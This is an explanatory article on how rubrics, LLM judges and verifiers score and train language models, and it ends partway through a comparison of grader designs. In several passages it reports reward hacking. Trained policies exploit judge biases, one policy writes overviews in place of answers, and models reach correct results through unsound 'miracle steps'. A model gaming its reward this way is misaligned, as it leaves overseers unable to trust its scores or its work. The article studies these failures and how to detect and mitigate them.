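# Rubrics, LLM judges and contextual verifiers as training and evaluation signals, and how they are gamed

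## What are rubrics, LLM judges and contextual verifiers, and how do they steer a model?

A rubric is a list of written criteria that a grader uses to score a piece of work. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces their use in AI back to it. In AI development, the grader is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the work is usually another model's output. Developers use the scores to train models, to pick the best of several outputs, to correct software agents while they work, and to rank models in benchmarks.

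The practice makes it possible to train models on tasks that a short program can't score. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a short program can do the scoring by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the tests. Much of the recent progress in reasoning models came from rewards of this kind, and Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes their success partly to fixed rules being harder to exploit than learned scorers. But no such program can judge a reply to a frightened patient, a research report or a web design, because many different versions are good and a bad one may fail in only one respect.

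Before rubrics, the usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions become the score. This works in any domain, but it needs a great many comparisons and yields a single number with no reasons attached. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models also tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. They present rubrics as a middle ground between right-or-wrong checking and preference ranking.

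Wolfe thinks no single paper deserves credit for rubrics, because they developed gradually as grading prompts became more detailed. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early landmark. It trained an assistant to be harmless using a short written list of principles, the same for every prompt, instead of human labels for harm. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a rubric as a constitution made specific to a particular prompt, while the constitution itself exists before any prompt arrives. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical dialogues. Chen and colleagues count 48,562 criteria for it, written by 262 physicians. Later that year Gunjal and colleagues moved prompt-specific rubrics from evaluation to training, where they served as the reward. This worked better than asking a judge for a plain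 rating out of ten.

### The working parts

Suppose a user says they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks which painkiller is safe for a headache. One *criterion* for the answer might be "recommends paracetamol as the first choice". A grader normally marks each criterion as met or not met. A *rubric* is the full list of criteria for that prompt, usually with a weight on each. HealthBench averages just under ten criteria per dialogue. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 per prompt and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They set the weights for these labels by hand, at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

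*Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a spectrum of rubrics, from Anthropic's general standard of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour to HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations. General criteria are easy to apply everywhere, but they often miss errors specific to a given case. For example, a grader using the criterion "Is accurate" gets no reminder that ibuprofen and warfarin together raise the risk of bleeding.

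*Presence-based* criteria reward an answer for including something, such as the paracetamol recommendation. *Absence-based* criteria penalise it for errors or unwanted content, such as telling the warfarin patient that aspirin is fine.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that assesses whether an output meets criteria, or how good it is. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Developers can also use a judge without a rubric, by asking it which of two answers is better or asking it for a score. Either way, the judge has biases. The known ones Wolfe lists include a preference for longer answers and for the judge's own outputs.

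*Verifier* is the broader term for any procedure that scores an output. Examples include a test suite that runs a program and reports which tests pass, a trained classifier, and an LLM judge with a rubric. These categories overlap. Gunjal and colleagues note that checking a sum against its known answer amounts to using a rubric with one criterion of weight 1.

A *contextual verifier* draws its criteria or checks from the task's surroundings, such as the code repository, the files or the running application. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Matplotlib, a Python charting library that crashed when users saved certain figures containing a small inset chart. Anyone with the bug report could write the criterion "the crash no longer happens". The paper's rubric-writing agent explored the repository first, and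 its criteria name the exact method that needs the fix. One of them also requires the inset to keep its position and size relative to the parent chart.

### From a prompt to an update

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical training loop. The model in training, called the *policy*, receives only the user's prompt, not the rubric. It writes 16 answers to the prompt, which differ because the sampling is random. The judge then receives the prompt, one answer and the whole rubric, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. The judge is instructed to mark a criterion with several parts as met only when the answer satisfies all of them.

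A formula turns the verdicts into a score. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score always lies between 0 and 1. An answer gets the weight of each good thing it contains and each bad thing it avoids. An empty answer can therefore score above zero, because it avoids all the bad things.

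Other teams word or score their rubrics differently. Gunjal and colleagues phrase their pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), which leaves the arithmetic the same but changes the question the judge has to answer. They also tried giving the judge the entire rubric and letting it weigh the criteria itself to produce one overall rating. This did best in their experiments, though it is somewhat less transparent than a weighted sum. *RubricArmor* (2026) drops weights and uses the share of criteria that pass.

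The score then has to change the policy. Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. The widely used algorithm before it, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to the policy just to estimate what score to expect. GRPO does without that model and compares each answer with the others in its group. For a group of $G$ answers, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

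$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Two mechanisms keep the changes small. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability. The other penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference copy, usually the model before this training. The loop then repeats with new prompts and the updated policy.

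By this point the verdicts on individual rubric items have been combined into a single number. Under plain GRPO, every token in the answer receives that number, including the tokens of a sentence that lost points, so the policy doesn't get the item-by-item breakdown that a person can read.

### One rubric, four answers

Here is the warfarin question with an invented four-criterion rubric and a group of four answers. Answer A is sound but leaves out a follow-up instruction. B only recommends paracetamol. C is the most thorough, but it also says ibuprofen is fine if taken with food. D suggests rest and a glass of water.

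| | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol as the first choice | +3 | met | met | met | not met |
| Advises emergency care if the headache is sudden and severe or follows a blow to the head | +2 | met | not met | met | not met |
| Advises telling the warfarin clinic if the pain lasts more than a few days | +1 | not met | not met | met | not met |
| Presents ibuprofen or aspirin as safe with warfarin | −4 | not met | not met | met | not met |
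| **Score** | | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.39 | +0.28 | −0.28 | −1.39 |
| **Score after one wrong verdict on C** | | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| **Advantage after that verdict** | | +0.65 | −0.22 | +1.09 | −1.53 |

The absolute weights add up to 10. Answer A gets 3 + 2, plus 4 for not endorsing ibuprofen, so it scores 0.9. C gets 3 + 2 + 1 but nothing for the ibuprofen criterion, so it scores 0.6. The mean score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. Training therefore pushes the policy firmly towards A and slightly away from C, as a doctor would want.

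Now suppose the judge accepts "with food" as an adequate warning and marks the ibuprofen criterion not met for answer C, while every other verdict stays the same. C's score rises to a perfect 1.0, and the mean rises to 0.75. Training now reinforces C, the dangerous answer, the most. A, the best answer, still scores 0.9 but loses more than half its advantage. B gave safe advice and the judge graded it correctly, but training now mildly discourages it instead of mildly encouraging it, because the mean has risen above its score.

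When a criterion has a negative weight, the judge has to report whether the answer contains the flaw it describes, not whether the answer is good, and a model can easily confuse the two. Mahmoud and colleagues' grading prompt includes two worked examples of this distinction.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make matters worse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that advantages grow when the scores in a group barely differ. Suppose 16 answers deserve identical scores, but the judge wrongly credits one of them with an extra criterion. That answer's advantage is about 3.87 whether the criterion was worth a tenth of the rubric or a hundredth, because the size of the error cancels out in the division. So a trivial mistake can dominate a group of otherwise equally good answers.

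### Proxy objectives and reward hacking

Developers want the warfarin answer to give good medical advice, but they optimise a rubric score from a particular judge. The score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in for the quality that people care about. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score while the intended quality stalls or falls. The term does not imply intent. A policy can hack a reward simply because training keeps reinforcing whatever scored well.

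Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, $B$ is the effect of the judge's systematic biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. They define reward hacking as the average of $B$ rising over training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or declines.

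In the worked example, a judge that misreads the ibuprofen sentence once adds noise, and over thousands of groups such errors push the policy in no consistent direction. If the same judge accepts "with food" as a warning every time, that bias pushes the policy in the same direction in each group that contains the phrase, and the policy will drift towards writing it.

Nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$ directly, so researchers use a second judge to check the one used in training. The *training judge* (some papers say proxy judge or training verifier) gives the scores used to update the model. The *reference judge*, sometimes called a gold judge, is a stronger model or panel used only to check the training judge's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they described as a stronger reference, not the truth.

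Even a flawless judge can miss errors that the rubric doesn't cover. If answer A had also told the patient to take double the usual dose of paracetamol, its score would still be 0.9, because no criterion mentions the dose. A reference judge with the same rubric would agree with every verdict. To catch such failures, researchers use *rubric-free judging*, in which a strong model picks the better of two answers without seeing the rubric.

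### Four uses of the same score

How much this matters depends on how strongly the score is being optimized, so the same rubric and judge can be quite safe in one use and very vulnerable to gaming in another.

A rubric is under the most optimization pressure when it is used as a *training reward*. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used 12,519 prompts with 16 answers each over five passes through the data, or about a million graded answers per run. When a judge's error raises an answer's score, the update makes similar answers more common in the next round, so the same error is rewarded more often. This can happen even if the policy never sees the rubric.

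*Choosing among finished candidates* is milder. A model writes several complete outputs, the verifier scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. Raghavendra and colleagues did this with 16 candidate code fixes per problem. The model's weights stay as they were, so a judge's blind spot can promote a bad candidate that happens to be in the pool, but it cannot make such candidates more frequent. Researchers express the pressure as a KL distance, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the model would ordinarily write. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the formula for picking the best of $n$:

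$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, that is 1.84 for 16 candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand. Each doubling of the pool adds less than 0.7, so raising the value by sampling more candidates soon takes a lot of compute.

Training can be put on the same scale, but only up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied learned reward models before rubrics became common, found that the KL distance rises steadily throughout reinforcement learning. But it also found that reinforcement learning needs a larger KL distance than best-of-$n$ selection both to improve the true score and to degrade it, so equal distances do not mean equal pressure. The ranking of the two uses rests more on training accumulating its gains than on any common unit.

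The third use is *feedback to a working agent*, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The agent submits a draft, a judge reports which criteria the draft misses, and the agent revises it. Anthropic offers developers a loop like this as its "outcomes" feature. Chen and colleagues describe a simpler version, called TICK, which turns an instruction into a yes-or-no checklist and uses the answers to guide revision. There are usually only a few rounds and no weights change, so the pressure is low compared with training. But the agent may read the criteria, or at least learn which ones it failed. It can aim at a criterion's wording on the first attempt, while a policy in training has to discover by trial and error what the judge rewards. Counting attempts therefore understates the pressure, and the best-of-$n$ formula does not apply.

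A *benchmark score* does not steer a model directly, because measuring a model does not change it. In HealthBench, for example, a model-based grader decides whether each criterion is met, and the results add up to an overall score, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Scores affect models indirectly and slowly, over many releases, as developers keep the training recipes that raise a prominent score and drop the ones that do not.

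A benchmark's criteria can also be used in training. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others. In one variant, they used the physicians' own criteria as the reward. The test prompts were new to that model, but it had already been trained on the same kind of criteria.

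## Are rubrics harder to game than the rewards they replace?

Good rubrics are usually harder to game than the rewards they replace. In most direct comparisons, training on rubric scores produced better models than training on a learned reward model or on a check of the final answer. But Mahmoud and colleagues and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) both found that policies over-optimise rubric scores too. The size of the advantage also depends a good deal on who measured it.

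There are good reasons to expect rubrics to be harder to game than the rewards they replace. Reward models pick up surface features such as length because they have to infer quality from people's choices. A rubric's author states what counts, and other qualities add nothing to the score unless the judge makes a mistake. The author may also have seen a reference answer that the policy never sees, which makes checking a response easier than writing one. When training goes wrong, people can read the rubric and add the missing criterion.

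### The rise and fall of a learned reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the classic measurement of how a learned reward is gamed. Having people rate every stage of training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. When they optimised a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

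Simple curves fit the gold score well. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ selection and for reinforcement learning respectively,

$$R_{\text{bon}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ reflects how much the optimisation improves real quality at first, and $\beta$ how quickly exploitation reduces that gain. Each method has its own values for both. Under the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

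Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. That is a problem in fields where expert raters are scarce. The drop in the gold score suggests that the small model's errors are systematic. If its score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than expected but would never drop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn directly from preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

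### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A response's length and tone don't affect a check on its final answer. But the check covers only that answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a proof.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then collected its solutions to 170 problems. Some solutions reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning, and the paper calls these *false positives*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways this happened, which four annotators with mathematical training checked and revised. The paper sorts the false positives into six types.

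| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests three cases and declares the rule true for all numbers | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
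| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after invalid working, with no derivation | 21 |

Many teachers would forgive the unchecked division, but a miracle step is more serious because it suggests that the model didn't solve the problem at all. To find out where these steps came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer with no working and looked at its 64 top-ranked replies. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other false positives. This suggests that the model had memorised answers, although the evidence is only correlational.

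The rate of false positives depends heavily on the problems. Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 questions that their small model had only ever got right through faulty reasoning. People judged the reasoning unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and in 12 of the 25 from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), only 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) from a different benchmark scored 3 or lower for the quality of their reasoning.

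To reward the reasoning itself, Mang and colleagues had Gemini write a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem. Each scheme gave points for the strategy, the calculations and the logic connecting them to the conclusion, and had to work for any valid method. Gemini then graded sample solutions, and a second small model learned to reproduce those grades. This model's score replaced the right-or-wrong reward. Nothing else in training changed.

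The main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. The share of problems with at least one correct, soundly reasoned attempt rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning, rose from about 58% to 84%.

The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118, probably because fuller derivations leave more room for small slips. But these counts leave out flawed solutions that earned full marks under the rubric, so the 71% fall in miracle steps covers only solutions that the rubric marked down.

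Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the training examples and verified the final results, so it may have favoured the rubric-trained model. Human annotators checked its verdicts on a sample of four solutions per problem from each model, which allows a comparison that doesn't rely on Gemini. Among solutions with correct answers, they found 251 sound and 152 unsound from the model trained on final answers, and 304 sound and 153 unsound from the rubric-trained model. The number of sound solutions rose, but the number of unsound ones barely changed, and their share of correct answers fell only from 38% to 33%. This is a real gain, but much smaller than the one in the headline numbers.

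Gemini seems to have graded strictly but fairly. It rejected about one in six of the solutions that people accepted, at nearly the same rate for both models. It passed eight unsound solutions from the baseline and only one from the rubric-trained model, so these errors would, if anything, have favored the baseline.

The experiment can't show that the rubric format itself caused the difference, because the rubric-trained model learned indirectly from Gemini's assessments of many solutions, while the baseline had only an answer key. A fairer test would have had Gemini score the solutions without a rubric, but Mang and colleagues considered that too expensive.

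### Why mistakes about the best answers do the most damage

No rubric is perfect, so it helps to know which imperfections matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical answer. Suppose training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, and write $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is then

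$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Training multiplies the original probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by an exponential of its score. We can measure true quality by rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume that the proxy gives the same spread of scores but in a partly wrong order. At $\lambda = 0.1$, training boosts an answer with a score of 1 about 148 times as much as an answer with a score of 0.5. Low-scoring answers almost disappear, so it hardly matters whether the proxy ordered them correctly. Nearly all of the trained model's answers are ones the proxy scored near the top, so mistakes there directly affect its output.

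If $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true rank of an answer with proxy score $u$, the average true rank after training is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\, e^{u/\lambda}\, du}{\lambda\,(e^{1/\lambda}-1)}$$

This is also the win rate, meaning how often the trained model's answer beats one from the starting model. Putting numbers into the formula shows how lopsided the effect is:

| Penalty λ | KL distance | Win rate, correct order | Win rate, bottom half reversed | Win rate, top half reversed |
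|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 2.91 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

A proxy that ranks the worst half of the answers in exactly reverse order does almost no harm, but one that reverses the best half reproduces the rise and fall seen in the 2022 experiments. Under light optimization pressure these rewards are hard to tell apart, so a short training run may not expose a bad one. Measuring the KL distance doesn't help either, because it is the same whether the order is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues also show that a proxy that correctly orders only the top tenth of answers performs close to the ideal at moderate KL distances.

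A model produces few excellent answers before training, so a reward model learning to tell such answers apart has few examples to learn from. Stronger models can supply more, but a reward model trained on their answers may just learn to recognise their style. In the medical experiments, a reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers produced a policy with a 22.4% win rate, compared with 26.8% when the reward model was trained on the starting model's own answers.

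Zhang and colleagues instead used the strong answers to improve a rubric:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The rubric scores a pool of answers from strong models, and the two highest-scoring answers go forward.
3. GPT-4.1 looks for what separates these two, and adds, splits or rewrites criteria accordingly.
4. The new rubric scores the pool again, and the process repeats with the new top two.

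One prompt described a girl with signs of a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro named the condition and each scored 18 out of 20, but only one said the patient needed urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The revised rubric included that step and a smaller point about other nerves, and under it the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The team then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. On medical prompts, the rubrics beat the better of the two reward models above only after refinement. First-draft rubrics gave a win rate of 21.7%, compared with 26.8% for the reward model, and refining them with four pairs of strong answers from varied models raised the rate to 34.4%. On finance prompts, the same refinement raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%.

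Refinement also delayed over-optimisation. In longer runs, policies trained on first-draft rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained on fully refined rubrics declined only late in the run. Even the refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3% for the first drafts, counting ties as failures.

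GPT-4.1 wrote these rubrics and also judged the win rates, though it judged without seeing the rubric. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup deliberately so that, as in the 2022 study, one model serves as the true standard and the experiment tests how well a rubric captures its preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because its criteria come from physicians, and the score on it rose from 0.300 with first drafts to 0.351.

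### How independent were the judges?

Gunjal and colleagues report the best-known gains. Their best rubric method beat plain ratings out of ten by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, both in relative terms. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit its blind spots would have scored higher on the test too. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the gain there, though smaller, is stronger evidence of real improvement.

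A further experiment on the held-out HealthBench prompts separates the value of the rubric format from the value of extra information. Plain ratings led to a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised that to 31.7%, and a rubric written without a reference answer did about as well, at 32.0%. A rubric written from the reference answer reached 35.9%. The fair comparison for this rubric is with the judge that saw the same reference answer, so its advantage is about four points rather than the twelve it has over plain ratings.

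*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tests the format more cleanly. A large Qwen model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions and scored pairs of answers on each item, with small programs helping to check exact requirements such as word counts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was then trained to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. In one comparison run, the same large model scored the answers using a near-identical prompt without a checklist. Training with checklists raised the smaller model's score on InFoBench, which measures how many of a user's requirements an answer meets, from 78.1% to 84.1%, while training without them lowered it to 76.1%.

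The results against specialised reward models were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Checklist training was the only method that improved all five benchmarks, but training with Skywork, a leading reward model, did better on the two benchmarks of general helpfulness, with 44.8% against 36.2% on AlpacaEval and a narrow lead on Arena-Hard. Checklist training did best on benchmarks that count satisfied requirements, much as its own training signal does. The gains were measured on automatic benchmarks, mostly scored by LLM judges, and not by people comparing the trained models.

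In early runs, the policy also sometimes gamed the reward by writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers dealt with this by adding a criterion requiring a direct answer without padding to every checklist.

Skywork was also better than the checklists at predicting which of two answers people prefer, but training with it often produced worse results. Rubrics may not be inherently worse at predicting preferences. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports the best average across four human-preference benchmarks, using a judge with no special training.

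Scores from judges in other model families are stronger evidence, but the gains they show can be small. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries, then had two unrelated judges score the resulting answers without the rubric. Every rubric-trained version beat its counterpart, but usually by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

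*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from human judges. Language models extracted research goals from published papers and wrote a rubric of ten criteria for each goal. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans, which a frozen copy of the model graded with the rubric. Because early runs produced longer and longer plans, the team penalised any plan over 750 words. Then 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal.

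The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave it an average of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the other plan. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan in 31 of 33 cases. This is impressive for a model that had only itself as a grader. However, nobody carried out the plans, and the experts also marked them against the rubrics, so they may have had the criteria in mind when choosing.

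For medical papers and other sciences, Goel and colleagues used three leading models as judges with the same kind of rubric and found relative gains of 12–22%. The models' judgments of individual machine-learning plans agreed only weakly with the experts', with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

However, the experts judged the trained model's plan clearer in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in 36%. During training, the model's own grader scored the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model outside the training loop, scored them as decreasingly so. The experts' judgments of feasibility agree with Claude's. Claude's overall scores began to diverge from the grader's after about step 120, and Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. The 70% preference is therefore for a model whose rubric training was stopped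 in time with the help of a stronger judge.

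## How far can a rubric score be trusted when no model is trained on it?

A rubric score is most trustworthy when the rubric contains an official answer. Cheap models then grade about as consistently as the best ones. When there is no official answer, judges may still agree with each other, but there is much less evidence that their scores reflect the quality of the work.

Specialists in educational testing distinguish between *reliability*, which means that different graders give the same work the same score, and *validity*, which means that the score measures what it is supposed to.

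Suppose a trial finds that a new drug shortens patients' lives. A rubric for summaries of the trial has four criteria: the summary names the drug, gives the number of patients, states an effect on survival and stays under 100 words. A summary claiming that the drug *lengthens* lives meets all four. Every careful grader will give it full marks, so the rubric is reliable, but the score doesn't show whether the summary is true. Changing the third criterion to "states that the drug shortened survival" would fix this. The criterion "gives a fair picture of the trial" has the opposite problem, because it describes the right quality but graders will interpret it differently.

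Reliability is the easier of the two to measure, since it takes only a few judges and no outside standard.

### Grading with an answer key

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and any official answers and marking criteria the examiners had published. Two mid-priced models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Lin added a sheet of official answers and a blank sheet. Each of these six model configurations then graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 grades.

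Among the model-written answers, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges explained only 0.2%. The rest came from judges disagreeing about particular answers. More reasoning effort raised the marks GPT-5.6 Luna received for its answers from 79% to 93%, but giving the judges more reasoning effort changed the marks they gave by less than one percentage point. The blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99%. Larger models from the same two companies gave much the same grades. The judges also didn't favour longer answers. Sonnet's were more than twice as long as Luna's and scored about the same on average.

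Lin had the judges regrade 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric removed to find out which part produced this agreement. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the judges, was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with the official answer but no criteria, and 0.628 with neither. Without the official answer, scores also rose by about seven percentage points, and reasoning effort began to matter because the judges had to work out the answer themselves. They did so on a mathematics question and a civics question, but on questions that they could only check against the official answer, the gaps between writers shrank to about a third of their former size.

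Lin concludes that nearly all of the rubric's benefit comes from the official answer. However, the experiment removed the criteria first and then the answer as well, so it never tested criteria alone. Criteria alone might have worked nearly as well, because they often contain the answer in pieces, as the corrected one in the drug-trial example does. Only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the writers to begin with. No human marked the answers, so the study is much stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

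### Work with no official answer

The essay questions came closest to testing criteria alone, because the examiners publish no official answers for them. The six writers' essays scored within about four percentage points of one another, even on a scale with 26 levels. Without human markers, Lin couldn't determine whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

Medical advice and research plans are more like these essays than like physics questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. But judges that rely only on a reference mark down correct answers that it omits.

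Expert criteria can supply some of the missing information. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two OpenAI models agreed with experts about which criteria a response met about as closely as two experts agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 in both cases. This agreement doesn't show that the criteria together measure quality well.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, using 51 practising lawyers as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three quality levels, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and nuance. For some tasks, the lawyers scored the answers with expert-written rubrics, and for others they compared the answers in pairs. On average, the rankings from pairwise comparisons had a correlation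 of 0.908 with the intended order, while those from rubric scores had a correlation of 0.150. Rubric scoring also took more than twice as long. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, answers from different quality levels earned the same points.

Those correlations exaggerate the gap because there were only three quality levels to rank. In individual judgments, the lawyers put the better answer ahead 66.9% of the time when comparing answers and 54.2% when scoring them with a rubric, where chance is 50%. The better answers were usually longer, and in a follow-up that reversed the lengths, the researchers estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference beyond chance. If the preference for length was pure bias, comparison had little real advantage over the rubrics. But a longer legal analysis may be better because it covers more. The rubrics may also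 have measured something useful that the instructions to Claude didn't vary, such as whether the answer found the relevant clause.

### Agreement on the wrong reading

Higher agreement among LLM judges doesn't necessarily mean that a rubric is better, though developers are tempted to treat it as a sign of quality because human ratings are expensive. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges from three companies. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses the judges disagreed about most to make them clearer. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. For medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

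A model that rewrites an ambiguous clause has no access to the meaning the experts intended, so its rewrite can lead every judge to the same wrong reading. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to settle what those clauses mean.

Dropping contested criteria may work better than rewriting them. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) reports that dropping them raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on JudgmentBench's legal tasks, although the remaining criteria cover less of the work. The LLM judges were also more lenient than people, marking 56–63% of criteria as met, while people marked 47%.

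Averages can also hide disagreement between judges. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three leading judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. A benchmark can therefore rank models reliably even if its scores for individual answers are unreliable. This disagreement affects training more because training uses the scores of individual answers.

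### Simple and elaborate graders

Even with a good rubric, developers have to decide how the judge should apply it. For the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five designs:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
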